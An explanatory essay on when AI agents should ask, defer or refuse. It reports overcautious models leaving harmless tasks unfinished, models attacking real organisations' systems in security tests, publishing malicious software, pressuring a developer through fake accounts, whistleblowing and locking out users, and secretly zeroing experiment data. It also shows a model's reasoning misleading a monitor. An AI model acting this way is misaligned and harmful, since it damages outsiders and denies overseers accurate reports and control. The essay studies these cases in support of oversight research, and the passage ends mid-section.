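The operator sees whether the pressure is high or normal. Opening the valve is urgent at high pressure and routine at normal pressure. The robot sees whether there is gas around the valve, which would make opening it hazardous. All four combinations of pressure and gas are equally likely. Leaving the valve shut causes a loss of 10 if the pressure is high and a loss of 4, from lost production, if it is normal. Opening it causes no loss if there is no gas. If there is gas, opening it causes a loss of 12 from injuries at normal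 pressure but 8 at high pressure, because a pressure alarm has already sent some workers away.

| Value of opening the valve rather than leaving it shut | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 10 − 0 = +10 | 10 − 8 = +2 |
| Routine | 4 − 0 = +4 | 4 − 12 = −8 |

An operator who decides alone opens the valve when opening it is urgent, for an average gain of (10 + 2)/4 = 3 over never opening it. A robot that decides alone opens it when doing so is safe, for an average gain of (10 + 4)/4 = 3.5. The best policy is for the robot to open the valve when it is safe and ask the operator when it detects gas. The operator then says yes if opening is urgent and no if it is routine, so the average gain is (10 + 4 + 2 + 0)/4 = 4. No policy can do better, because the valve opens in exactly the three cases where opening it helps.

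The robot is the better judge overall, but it should defer to the operator exactly when it detects danger. Refusing whenever it detected gas would be right at normal pressure. At high pressure, refusing would do more harm than the injuries it prevented, and only the operator can tell whether the pressure is normal or high.

The robot also opens the valve in the routine, safe case, where the operator would have left it shut. If the operator had already decided to keep it shut, opening it would override that decision. To avoid this, the robot could always report what its detector shows and leave every decision to the operator. The average gain would still be 4.

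Now suppose the alarm is broken, so that nobody has left and opening the valve in gas subtracts 12 at any pressure. The urgent, hazardous case falls from +2 to −2. Nothing the operator could see would now justify opening the valve in gas, so the robot can refuse whenever it detects gas. The average gain is 3.5.

| Policy | Alarm works (+2) | Alarm broken (−2) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator decides alone | 3 | 2 |
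| Robot decides alone, refusing whenever there is gas | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Robot asks if there is gas, and the operator takes the question as a warning | 4 | 3.5 |
| Robot asks if there is gas, and the operator ignores what the question implies | 4 | 3 |

With the alarm broken, asking is as good as refusing only if the operator understands that a question means there is gas. An operator who thinks the question is routine expects opening the valve at high pressure to be worth (10 − 2)/2, or 4, and says yes when they should say no.

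The robot should therefore ask when the human might know something that would make the action right, and refuse when nothing the human could know would make it right. The few hard stops that Strom would keep in hospital ordering software fit the second case. To tell which case applies here, the robot needs to know whether the alarm has worked. If it wrongly believed that the alarm was broken, it would refuse at high pressure and lose the benefit of asking.

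### What the game assumes

Garber and colleagues assume that the human and the assistant share the same payoff, and they warn that a payoff formula may not capture everything the human cares about. The file-deletion user might dislike having code run on her computer without her permission. The assistant does this half the time and gains 3/4 on average, so if her dislike amounted to more than 1.5 each time, it should always ask. If one side's gain were instead the other's loss, talking would not help, because messages that don't themselves affect payoffs would achieve no more than meaningless ones, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

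The game also lasts only one round. An assistant that disables its off switch to run a harmless script gets the payoff from that script, and the game ends. In practice, the switch might still be disabled when the assistant later proposes something worse, and the one-round payoff doesn't include that risk. The results therefore support occasionally acting without permission more strongly than removing the human's ability to stop the machine. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the game to design agents that are guaranteed to defer.

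Real users are not perfectly rational, and full information can sometimes confuse them. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. From a long manual she would learn what each setting is worth, and from a short summary she would learn only which is better. Under one standard model of human error, in which people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, she averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The difference is slight, but it contradicts the rule that more information never hurts.

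Both sides also have to know the rules of the game and find the best pair of policies, and finding that pair can be computationally intractable in larger games. Garber and colleagues prove by example that more information can reduce deference, but they don't estimate how often this happens in real life or how large the effect is.

Finally, the game has no penalty for asking questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents that question the same person, so answering one question can delay the answer to another. Frequent questions may also lead to alert fatigue. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a penalty for asking and shows that a robot may not ask a supervisor who would ignore what the question implies.

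## A warehouse robot that sees a hazard its supervisor cannot

Tong's model, which attaches a penalty to every question, includes a worked example. A floor operator with no background in robotics supervises a wheeled robot arm in a warehouse. The robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf with a fast, long-reach grasp. Its depth cameras and force sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the grasp will tip the stack into the aisle. The operator can't see this from the floor, so the grasp looks like a promising way to fetch the item quickly.

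The robot can go ahead with the pick or ask its supervisor first. If it asks, she can allow the pick or stop it, but she cannot step in if it goes ahead without asking. She has private information too, because the robot doesn't know how she weighs speed against safety.

### Why the robot does not ask

The operator can judge the pick only by its visible results.

| Result | Chance if the bracket is failing | Chance if the rack is sound | Value to the operator |
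|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples and blocks the aisle | 70% | 0% | −1,000 |
| The robot drops the item | 20% | 0% | −700 |
| Normal pick | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | 0% | 15% | +200 |
| Pick 30% faster, no incident | 0% | 80% | +500 |

A pick from a failing rack is worth 0.7 × (−1,000) + 0.2 × (−700) = −840 on average. A pick from a sound one is worth 0.8 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430.

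The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the pick is hazardous, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 from letting the pick proceed and 0 from stopping it. She would stop it only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 430/(430 + 840), or about 0.34. This is the refusal threshold with H = 840 and I = 430, but here the human applies it.

Suppose the operator treats a question from the robot as routine. Her estimate stays at 30%, so she would approve the pick. Asking would lower both sides' payoffs by 100, because it interrupts her work, and would not change her decision. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking, and nine times out of ten the stack topples or the item falls. This happens even though the robot has detected the danger, has the same goal as the operator, and can contact her.

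### A question that works as a warning

Suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only if it has detected a hazard. The question is then an implicit message, like the file-deletion assistant's, and it raises the operator's estimate of the probability of a hazard from 30% to 100%. She compares −840 for letting the pick continue with 0 for stopping it, and stops it.

Tong puts the gain from this arrangement at 96 per proposed pick, averaged over two kinds of operator because the robot doesn't know which kind it has. In the example, half of all operators have the values in the table, and the other half would not want to stop the pick even if the bracket were failing. (Tong doesn't explain why. Perhaps they know that the aisle is empty and the stock is worthless.) When there is a hazard, asking spares the first kind of operator a loss of 840 but imposes a loss of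 100, for a net gain of 740. The second kind only loses 100. The average gain is 320, and since 30% of picks are hazardous, the gain per pick is 0.3 × 320 = 96.

If the chance that the operator would want to stop the pick is above 100/840, or about 0.12, a robot that has detected a hazard should ask. This threshold does not depend on the operator's initial estimate of the danger. If hazards are rarer, the arrangement is worth less overall, but the robot should still ask whenever it finds one.

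The robot must ask only about unsound racks. If it asked about every pick, the operator would learn nothing from a question and would go back to expecting +49, and the payoff from each pick would be 100 lower than before.

### What a question should cost

With these payoffs, asking about a known hazard is worthwhile as long as the question reduces the payoff by less than 420. Real robots are often less sure what is wrong. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) worked out when a robot that has just failed at a task should act on its own diagnosis and when it should ask a person.

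In their simulation, the right repair carries a penalty of 1, and a wrong one adds another 10. Asking a question adds 3, and the person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the average penalty is 11 − 10p for acting on it and 6 − 1.5p for asking first, so asking is better when p is below about 0.59. If the penalty for a question is 6, the threshold falls to 0.24, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

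The six vision-language models tested did not follow this rule. Three asked every time, however large the penalty for asking, and one asked in fewer than 30% of cases even when the penalty was small. These were small open models, so stronger ones may do better.

The warehouse example assumes that a robot with the right sensor knows about the hazard, and the same study gives reason to doubt this. When the simulated arm dropped an object, a simple program identified the cause from the force readings 98.6% of the time, but the best program using camera images reached only 55%. Given only images, the language models did no better than if they had always named the most common cause. Four of the six language models improved when they received the force readings as ten lines of text, though the best still reached only 54%. A warehouse robot could likewise have a sensor that registers the failing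 bracket and a controller that never receives the reading or cannot interpret it.

### Learning from falling loads

An operator who ignores questions may still learn about the danger from what happens after each pick. Tong assumes that the hazard persists from one round to the next. In the example, a toppled stack or a dropped item proves that the pick is hazardous, because neither happens with a sound rack. Even a normal pick is twice as likely if the bracket is failing, so it raises the operator's estimate that the bracket is failing from 30% to 46%, above her threshold. One pick from a failing rack is therefore always enough to make her willing to stop the next one, but the average loss from that first pick is 840.

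The operator needs more picks to reach her threshold when each result reveals less. Tong proves that she needs on average between L/η and (L + M)/η picks, where L is the distance from her starting estimate to her threshold, measured in log-odds, η is the average evidence from one pick, and M is the most evidence that one pick can give. In an invented example, hazardous picks cause a spill 20% of the time and sound ones 10%, and the operator starts at 5% with the same threshold of 0.34. She would need between 51 and 67 hazardous picks on average.

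The robot can speed this up by asking even when it expects her to ignore the question. In this version of the model, she decides whether to step in before she learns that the robot has asked, so the question affects her choice only from the next round. The first question therefore loses 100 without preventing the load from falling. But if she knows that the robot asks only about hazards, she will stop the pick next time. Asking is better than never asking if the chance that she would want to stop a hazardous pick exceeds 100/(840γ), where γ is how much the next round counts relative to this one. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.9 raises this threshold only from 0.12 to 0.13.

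Both routes teach the operator about one lasting hazard. When the robot asks about a new one, such as a failing bracket on another rack, she needs to know whether its questions are generally justified. The most obvious evidence would be whether the load falls, but nobody can see that if the pick is stopped. Somebody would have to inspect the bracket and tell her the result.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) suggests that such reports would help. In its experiment, 80 students tried to pick out faulty products with the help of an alarm. Students whose alarm was right 90% of the time, more often than they were themselves, relied on it too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in the alarm, their use of it and their accuracy. Students whose alarm was right only 70%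 of the time relied on it too much, even with feedback.

### How false alarms undo a warning

When the robot questions a pick, the operator should stop the pick only if more than about a third of the robot's questions are genuine. If 30% of picks are hazardous, as in the example, the robot can easily meet this threshold. If only one pick in 100 is hazardous and the robot always detects it, the robot must raise false alarms on fewer than 2% of sound picks. Above that rate, the operator would be right to ignore it. Alarm designers tend to accept many more false alarms because, as Wiczorek and Meyer explain, they set the trigger very low to avoid missing a real emergency.

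Tornado warnings show what can happen when many alarms are false. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that 74% of US tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms. Taking shelter is a minor inconvenience compared with being caught in a tornado, so people should still respond when only about a quarter of warnings are real. Yet *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which covers 1986 to 2004, found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

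The evidence is mixed. Trainor and colleagues cite several studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no such effect. In their survey, a county's actual false alarm rate predicted whether people took shelter, but it did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. Making warnings more accurate may not be enough to regain people's attention. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds about road hazards whether or not the sounds were highly reliable.

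Too many questions can wear people down even if each one is reasonable. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. An Anthropic test reported by Hyrax gives stronger evidence. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker caught 89%. As with doctors and drug alerts, a warehouse operator who has approved fifty harmless picks may not read the question about the bracket.

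### If the robot could stop on its own

Tong's model does not give the robot the option of leaving the item on the shelf, so the table below adds it. The table assumes that the robot is certain about the bracket and that half of operators would want the pick anyway. The pick is worth either 100 or 400 to those operators. Both figures are invented.

| Robot's response to the failing bracket | Average if the pick is worth 100 to them | Average if it is worth 400 to them |
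|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead | −370 | −220 |
| Asks an operator who treats the question as routine | −470 | −320 |
| Asks an operator who treats it as a warning | −50 | +100 |
| Stops without asking | 0 | 0 |

Stopping prevents the accident even if the operator ignores every question, so it removes the failure in Tong's example. But the robot may block a pick that the operator has good reason to want. If she understands its questions, asking is better than stopping once the pick is worth more than 200 to the operators who want it. A robot that doesn't know how much they value speed cannot tell which column applies. A faulty sensor is another risk, since stopping a safe pick loses 430 for an operator with the values in the first table.

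If nobody else can reach the shelf, stopping comes close to an override. The robot could also stop first and then ask. The loss would still be 100, plus the delay, but the load would stay on the shelf while the supervisor decided.

Her answer might still be hard to interpret. If she took the question as a warning, "go ahead" means that she wants the pick despite the bracket, and the robot should obey. If she took it as routine, "go ahead" means only that she still expects +49. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) proposes rules for what a human must include when overriding a robot's caution, such as explicitly acknowledging the specific hazard. If she said "I know the bracket is failing, go ahead", the robot would know that she wanted the pick despite the hazard.

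In Alt's experiments, six models carried out eleven laboratory and household tasks in which a harmless-sounding instruction was dangerous because of something in the scene. In 73% of the runs that ended in a dangerous act, the model had pointed out the hazard first. When a model declined, a scripted operator insisted up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. Models then gave way in 22% of cases when controlling a robot, compared with 10% when only answering questions in a chat. About three quarters of all reversals followed the operator's first reassurance. In one task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that an item meant for a fridge of chemical supplies was a *Salmonella* culture and declined to put it there. The operator replied that the fridge was fine, and the model complied.

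Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never gave way. But when controlling the simulated arm, they left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished, partly because of faults in the simulation. They also declined or stopped to ask in 84% of the tasks that had a safe solution. In the warehouse, such a solution might be a slower grasp. Alt designed the dangerous tasks so that declining was clearly right. The experiments therefore don't test whether a model would give way to an operator who knew better.

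### When more autonomy does no harm

*The Oversight Game* gives conditions under which a machine can ask less often without making the human worse off. Both sides see the same situation, and at each step the machine chooses to act or ask while the human chooses to trust or oversee. The human can correct the machine or shut it down only if it asks and they oversee. Tong's model uses the same choices but adds private information.

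The first condition is that each side's payoff consists of a shared part and a separate part that its own behaviour cannot change. The second, called the *ask-burden assumption*, is that the human's separate part is no lower when the machine acts than when it asks. If both conditions hold and acting is at least as good as asking for the machine, it is also at least as good for the human.

The proof takes two steps. Suppose acting instead of asking raises the machine's payoff by 3. The machine's separate part has not changed, so the shared part must have risen by 3. The human's payoff then rises by at least 3, because the human's separate part does not fall. If the human valued being asked, and acting lowered the human's separate part by 5, the human would be 2 worse off and the guarantee would fail.

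A common payoff satisfies both conditions, because there are no separate parts. But the guarantee is then almost trivial, since whatever is good for the machine is by definition good for the human. It holds even when the load falls in Tong's warehouse. If the operator would ignore the question, asking yields −940 and acting yields −840, so acting is better for both. The theorem compares acting with asking a human whose behavior stays the same, not with what the two could achieve if she learned to treat questions as warnings.

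When the human's and the machine's payoffs differ, the conditions exclude the most worrying machines. If the human can only shut the machine down, the paper's guarantee holds only if the action is worth at least as much to the human as to the machine. A robot rewarded only for speed might value the hazardous pick at +430. By acting instead of asking an operator who would stop it, the robot would gain 430, while her payoff would fall from −100 to −840. A designer can use the guarantee only after ruling out such rewards. If the two payoffs differ by at most δ, a weaker result applies, and the human gains whenever the machine gains more than 2δ.

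The paper also tests whether the two sides can learn when to ask and when to oversee. In a simulated grid with lava, the overseer could recognise danger but did not know the route, and corrected the machine by choosing a safe move at random. The pair still learned to reach the goal without touching lava, and the overseer intervened on about 28% of moves. In a second test, two language models, one playing the human, handled office and household tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the machine asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. But the simulation treated every risky step as safe once the machine asked and the "human" oversaw it, so the overseer never had to work out what the machine had seen.

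## Language models given orders based on false or partial information

The supervisor in Tong's warehouse knows less than the robot, but she never tells it anything false. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had worked from false information. The models were taking security tests and had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. A mistake in the set-up had given them access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

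The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the connection. After OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 earlier runs and found three incidents in July. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and examined the first three in detail.

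| Model | What it took the real systems to be | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It tried to give up, could not, and entered an outside organisation's system |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was taking part in the exercise | It copied and changed user records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | It published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed |
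| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, with targets meant for other contestants | It entered an outside system, then recognised a real company and stopped |

### What the people knew and what the models could see

The people in charge knew which systems they had permission to attack, but did not list those systems in their instructions. The models could see signs of the real internet, such as genuine security certificates and the names of real companies. In each run, the models worked for 10 to 34 hours without a message from a person, so nobody combined the two sets of information.

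The statement about internet access gave a model no evidence about whether the set-up had failed, because its writers would have written the same thing either way. Similarly, a plant operator who cannot see a gas leak would give the same order whether or not there was one. The models did have some reason to suspect a simulation, since designers deliberately put realistic details into these tests. The internal research model also detected that some replies came back too fast for a real connection.

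Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that the internet might be real. It wrote that publishing its package would then be "NOT okay", but decided it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies labelled 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. The figures for the internal research model were 66% and 31% while it debated the question.

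Part of this gap is reasonable, because the copies had not seen the statement that there was no internet access. But Mythos 5 also treated strong signs of a real internet as proof of an elaborate simulation. It took security companies' scanners for scripted actors when they installed its package.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. Just after Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a real attack, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less and added that its next step, registering an account, did no harm in itself.

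Even the lower figure was probably high enough to justify stopping. Under the formula for the refusal threshold, going ahead at 5% is right only if harming a real company is less than 19 times as bad as interrupting a test. At 1%, the harm must be less than 99 times as bad.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it was part of the exercise, because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the test network. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that it had none. Asking the people in charge would have settled the matter, since only they could know what they had authorised.

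### When better evidence changed nothing

To find out what would have stopped the models, Anthropic edited the transcripts and ran the models again from chosen points. With the transcripts unedited, Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's system in 69% of re-runs. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a firm note from the people running the test reduced it to zero.

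Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of re-runs in which it mentioned that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an unmistakable statement that it had reached the live internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route, and in 22% of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

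Opus 4.7 stopped when it learned that it had no permission, so its mistake came mostly from its information rather than its values. That is less clear for Mythos 5, which changed course only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model that acknowledges a possible harm and continues anyway may be giving too much weight to finishing its task. The assistance games assume that the human and the robot share the same payoff, which does not describe such a model well.

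Anthropic changed its view in a similar way. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models (the harness is the software that runs a test). In September it identified two faults in the models: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm. It also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed from what they had written.

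In July, the internal research model stopped by itself, which made it look like the encouraging case. When Anthropic re-ran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, there would be a 57% chance that it was still going after 100 actions.

The models' written reasoning can also mislead whoever checks it. An automated monitor that read both Mythos 5's reasoning and its actions flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

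### What it would have cost to stop and report

A model that stopped at every realistic detail would be useless for security testing. But if a more cautious model had stopped to report in 1% of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched, it would have caused about 1,410 interruptions, or 235 for each of the six harmful runs found in that search. If each interruption takes a few minutes of somebody's time, or at worst means repeating a test, 235 interruptions are well worth accepting to prevent a break-in at a real company.

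A model also needs a working way to stop. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could not finish, and tried to end the task. The command failed because the test's designers had made another mistake in the set-up. The model tried seven more times during the run, and looked for other targets between attempts.

Giving a model a working way to end its task can make a large difference to whether it continues. Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When re-run from the point where its original target went down, the model always gave up within four turns. When re-run from the point where it debated whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time.

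Training affects whether a model uses such an exit. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It gave the first tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It trained the second without those tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. An assistant that stops and asks less is more pleasant in ordinary use, and the disadvantage appears only in rare situations like these. Tests before release did not reveal it, and Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8.

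Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a test where it had the correct information, so false information cannot be the whole explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the actions did any real harm.

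In a simulation modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake. Because this was true, the test cannot show how often they would wrongly conclude that a real system is fake. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested.

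### Reporting a user's apparent crime

A model can also do harm by acting against the people it works for. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that, in tests, the model sometimes took drastic action when it found apparent wrongdoing.

In the main example, the model managed information for a simulated pharmaceutical company. Its instructions were to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedure. A simulated user asked a simple, loosely related question. While looking into it, the model found a memo and other documents indicating that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial from the regulator and then destroy the original data. Before the user could intervene, the model sent a summary to two US government bodies, with copies to a whistleblower address at a third and to a news organisation.

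In other tests of this kind, the model overrode its users by locking them out of systems. An email to a regulator leaves users in control of their systems, but neither they nor the model can unsend it.

These reports came from scenarios that combined extreme wrongdoing, access to the necessary tools, and a prompt that encouraged initiative. Subtler prompts produced similar but less extreme actions. Anthropic also used an automatic classifier to search 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested.

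| Model | Conversations with such an action | Share of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 58 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 42 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | 9% |

The shares depend on which scenarios the testers chose, so they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative. Opus 4 was somewhat more prone to such actions than the others.

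Anthropic considered this kind of whistleblowing "perhaps appropriate in principle", but warned that it could misfire if a model had incomplete or misleading information. The tests illustrate this problem, because researchers had invented the documents. If a mistake in the set-up had connected the model's email to the outside world, real regulators and journalists would have received a detailed accusation of a nonexistent fraud, because the model took a simulation for reality. Mythos 5 did harm through the opposite mistake, taking real systems for a simulation.

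Later results vary between models. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* staged a range of realistic misconduct and found that some model families reported it far more often than others. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on self-initiated risky behaviour.

Other tests, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, gave models research work at an AI laboratory that they objected to. Several models interfered without permission but disclosed it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced some of an experiment's essential data with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted this only when asked directly. Secret interference is worse for the people in charge than an open refusal, because they may act on false results without knowing that anything is wrong.

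### Two companies' rules for harmful instructions

The table compares the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 with the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Each document describes how the company's models should behave. Operators and developers are the businesses that build products on a model.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
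| Whose instructions rank first | Usually Anthropic's, then operators', then users', though not strictly | OpenAI's fixed rules, then system-level instructions, then developers', then users' |
| When to ask or object | Raise concerns openly, and seek confirmation before potentially destructive actions | Ask when a wrong guess would be costly, point out problems, and stay within the agreed scope |
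| When to decline | When a task is sufficiently unethical, even if Anthropic requests it | When the request breaks a higher-ranking rule |
| Acting alone against wrongdoing | Rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now | Do not act as an enforcer of law or morality |

The constitution gives a model more room to refuse on ethical grounds, describing it as a conscientious objector. But it ranks safety ahead of the model's other ethical judgements, and safety here means above all not undermining human oversight. A Claude model may therefore decline to help with something it thinks wrong, but may not deceive or sabotage the people in charge, or resist being shut down. The Model Spec relies more on the order of authority. Under it, a model should not pursue goals of its own that its instructions don't support, such as whistleblowing.

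Under both documents, the model that found the drug-trial memo could have refused further help and told the user why, but should not have written to the regulator. Neither document treats the instruction to act boldly as permission to do anything the model considers right. Still, an operator who tells a model to follow its conscience over routine procedure has arguably authorised some independent action, and it is unclear how much.

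The rules also cover the security tests. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, to consider what would be at stake if it were real, and to report that it cannot complete a task rather than bypass a safeguard. Anthropic published this text before Mythos 5's test, so writing the rule down was not enough to make the model follow it.

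### Why refuse rather than intervene?

Anthropic's constitution gives several reasons why a model should be slower to act on its own than a human employee with the same evidence. The 2026 incidents unexpectedly support some of these reasons, though not always in ways that favor obedience.

One objection to intervening is that a model often lacks context. The memo about the drug trial might have been a draft the company's lawyers had already rejected, or part of a training exercise. But Opus 4.7 also lacked context when it did harm by continuing with its task. Missing context is a reason to ask or stop, and it counts against obeying a dangerous order as well as against intervening.

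A model may also have no way to verify what it suspects. The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens (fragments of text, each roughly a short word) testing whether its internet was real, and reached the wrong answer. It was wrong again in 75% of re-runs of that stretch. More thinking did not correct its bias. A person with access to the network settings could have checked them. An employee who finds a suspicious memo can ask a colleague or wait a day, which a model often cannot do.

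A third reason is that models can be deceived. If people knew that a model reported fraud to regulators, anyone able to place files where it would read them could use it to accuse a rival. Someone got a robot to walk off a table just by promising to catch it, and a false memo could likewise be enough to trigger a report. Someone could also trick a model into refusing a legitimate request, but the person who made the request would notice and could get the work done another way. Obeying orders doesn't protect a model from deception either, because a liar can tell it that a real target is simulated.

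The last reason is that many copies of a model can make the same error. All four Opus 4.7 runs mistook the same real company for the fictional target. Four employees working separately might also have made that mistake, but it is more likely that at least one of them would have stopped to ask.

Even if each copy of a model is very accurate, many copies together can make many false accusations. As an invented example, suppose one in 10,000 work sessions involves a serious fraud, and the model detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent sessions. In a million sessions, it would report 90 real frauds and about 1,000 that did not exist, so only about 8% of its accusations would be right. Because the copies share the same weaknesses, they might repeatedly accuse the same kinds of innocent users, such as novelists with realistic plots or companies that run fraud training.

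This is a stronger argument against writing to outsiders than against refusing, because a false refusal wastes some of the user's time, while a false accusation can harm people who never learn what the model misread. With the same 8% chance of being right, refusing is justified if helping with a real fraud is more than about 11 times as bad as refusing an honest user. For a report to the police, the comparison is between a missed fraud and a false accusation, and few people would accept 11 false accusations to catch one criminal.

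### When only the model has seen the harm

Refusing does not help the patients in the drug trial. If the model declines to continue and tells only a user who is part of the fraud, the company can finish the work without the model. The patients then remain exposed to a danger they cannot object to because they don't know about it.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that this will become more common. Models used inside companies can read files and staff messages, and may see evidence that no honest employee sees. The article accepts that whistleblowing by models is currently unintended and undesirable, but says this is partly because nobody has trained them to do it well, for instance by matching the strength of a report to the strength of the evidence. Training might therefore reduce the false alarm rate in the example above.

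Handing work to machines can also remove people who might have objected. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues had people tell a human or a language model how far to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting dice rolls, where false reports could take money from a charity. Earlier experiments had suggested that people request profitable misconduct more readily from AI agents than from humans, and that AI agents comply more often. The study found that third-party observers who can report misconduct can contain the harm. If models replace both the employee who might refuse and the colleague who might report, a ban on models reporting misconduct has a greater downside than it does today.

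In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a middle course in which a model may report the organisation that made or deployed it, but only through authorised channels. These start with the company's own compliance staff, followed by an independent auditor and then a regulator. An institution checks whether the model had legitimate access to the information and whether reliable evidence contradicts the claim, and it hides the source's identity. The scheme does not count reports about users as whistleblowing, because a user's right to privacy raises different questions.

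Screening would reduce the false alarms. If the first reviewer in the invented example passed on all 90 reports of real fraud and rejected 95% of the mistaken ones, 140 reports would get through, and 64% of them would be correct. Reviewers would need time to read about 1,090 reports per million sessions, and they would need to reject the false ones for good reasons, not dismiss reports out of habit as doctors do with drug alerts.

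The proposal also depends on the reviewers being honest. Compliance staff who answer to the executives in the memo might suppress the report, so the proposal lets urgent cases go directly to an outside auditor or regulator. The memo gave a date for destroying the trial data, which would make the case urgent, but anyone forging such a memo could also include a date.

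## Formal proposals for keeping the human in control of a better-informed machine

Writing rules for a model does not guarantee that it will follow them, as Mythos 5 showed. Other researchers try to define human control exactly enough to support proofs, and to find goals that would make a machine meet those definitions. They usually want *corrigibility*, a machine's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down.

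Nate Soares and colleagues gave the standard informal definition of corrigibility in 2015. A corrigible machine lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it keeps itself and any machines it builds open to correction. By this standard, people remain in control of a machine that overrides them only if they can still stop it afterwards and it has not misled them about whether to do so.

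### Four definitions and a chatbot

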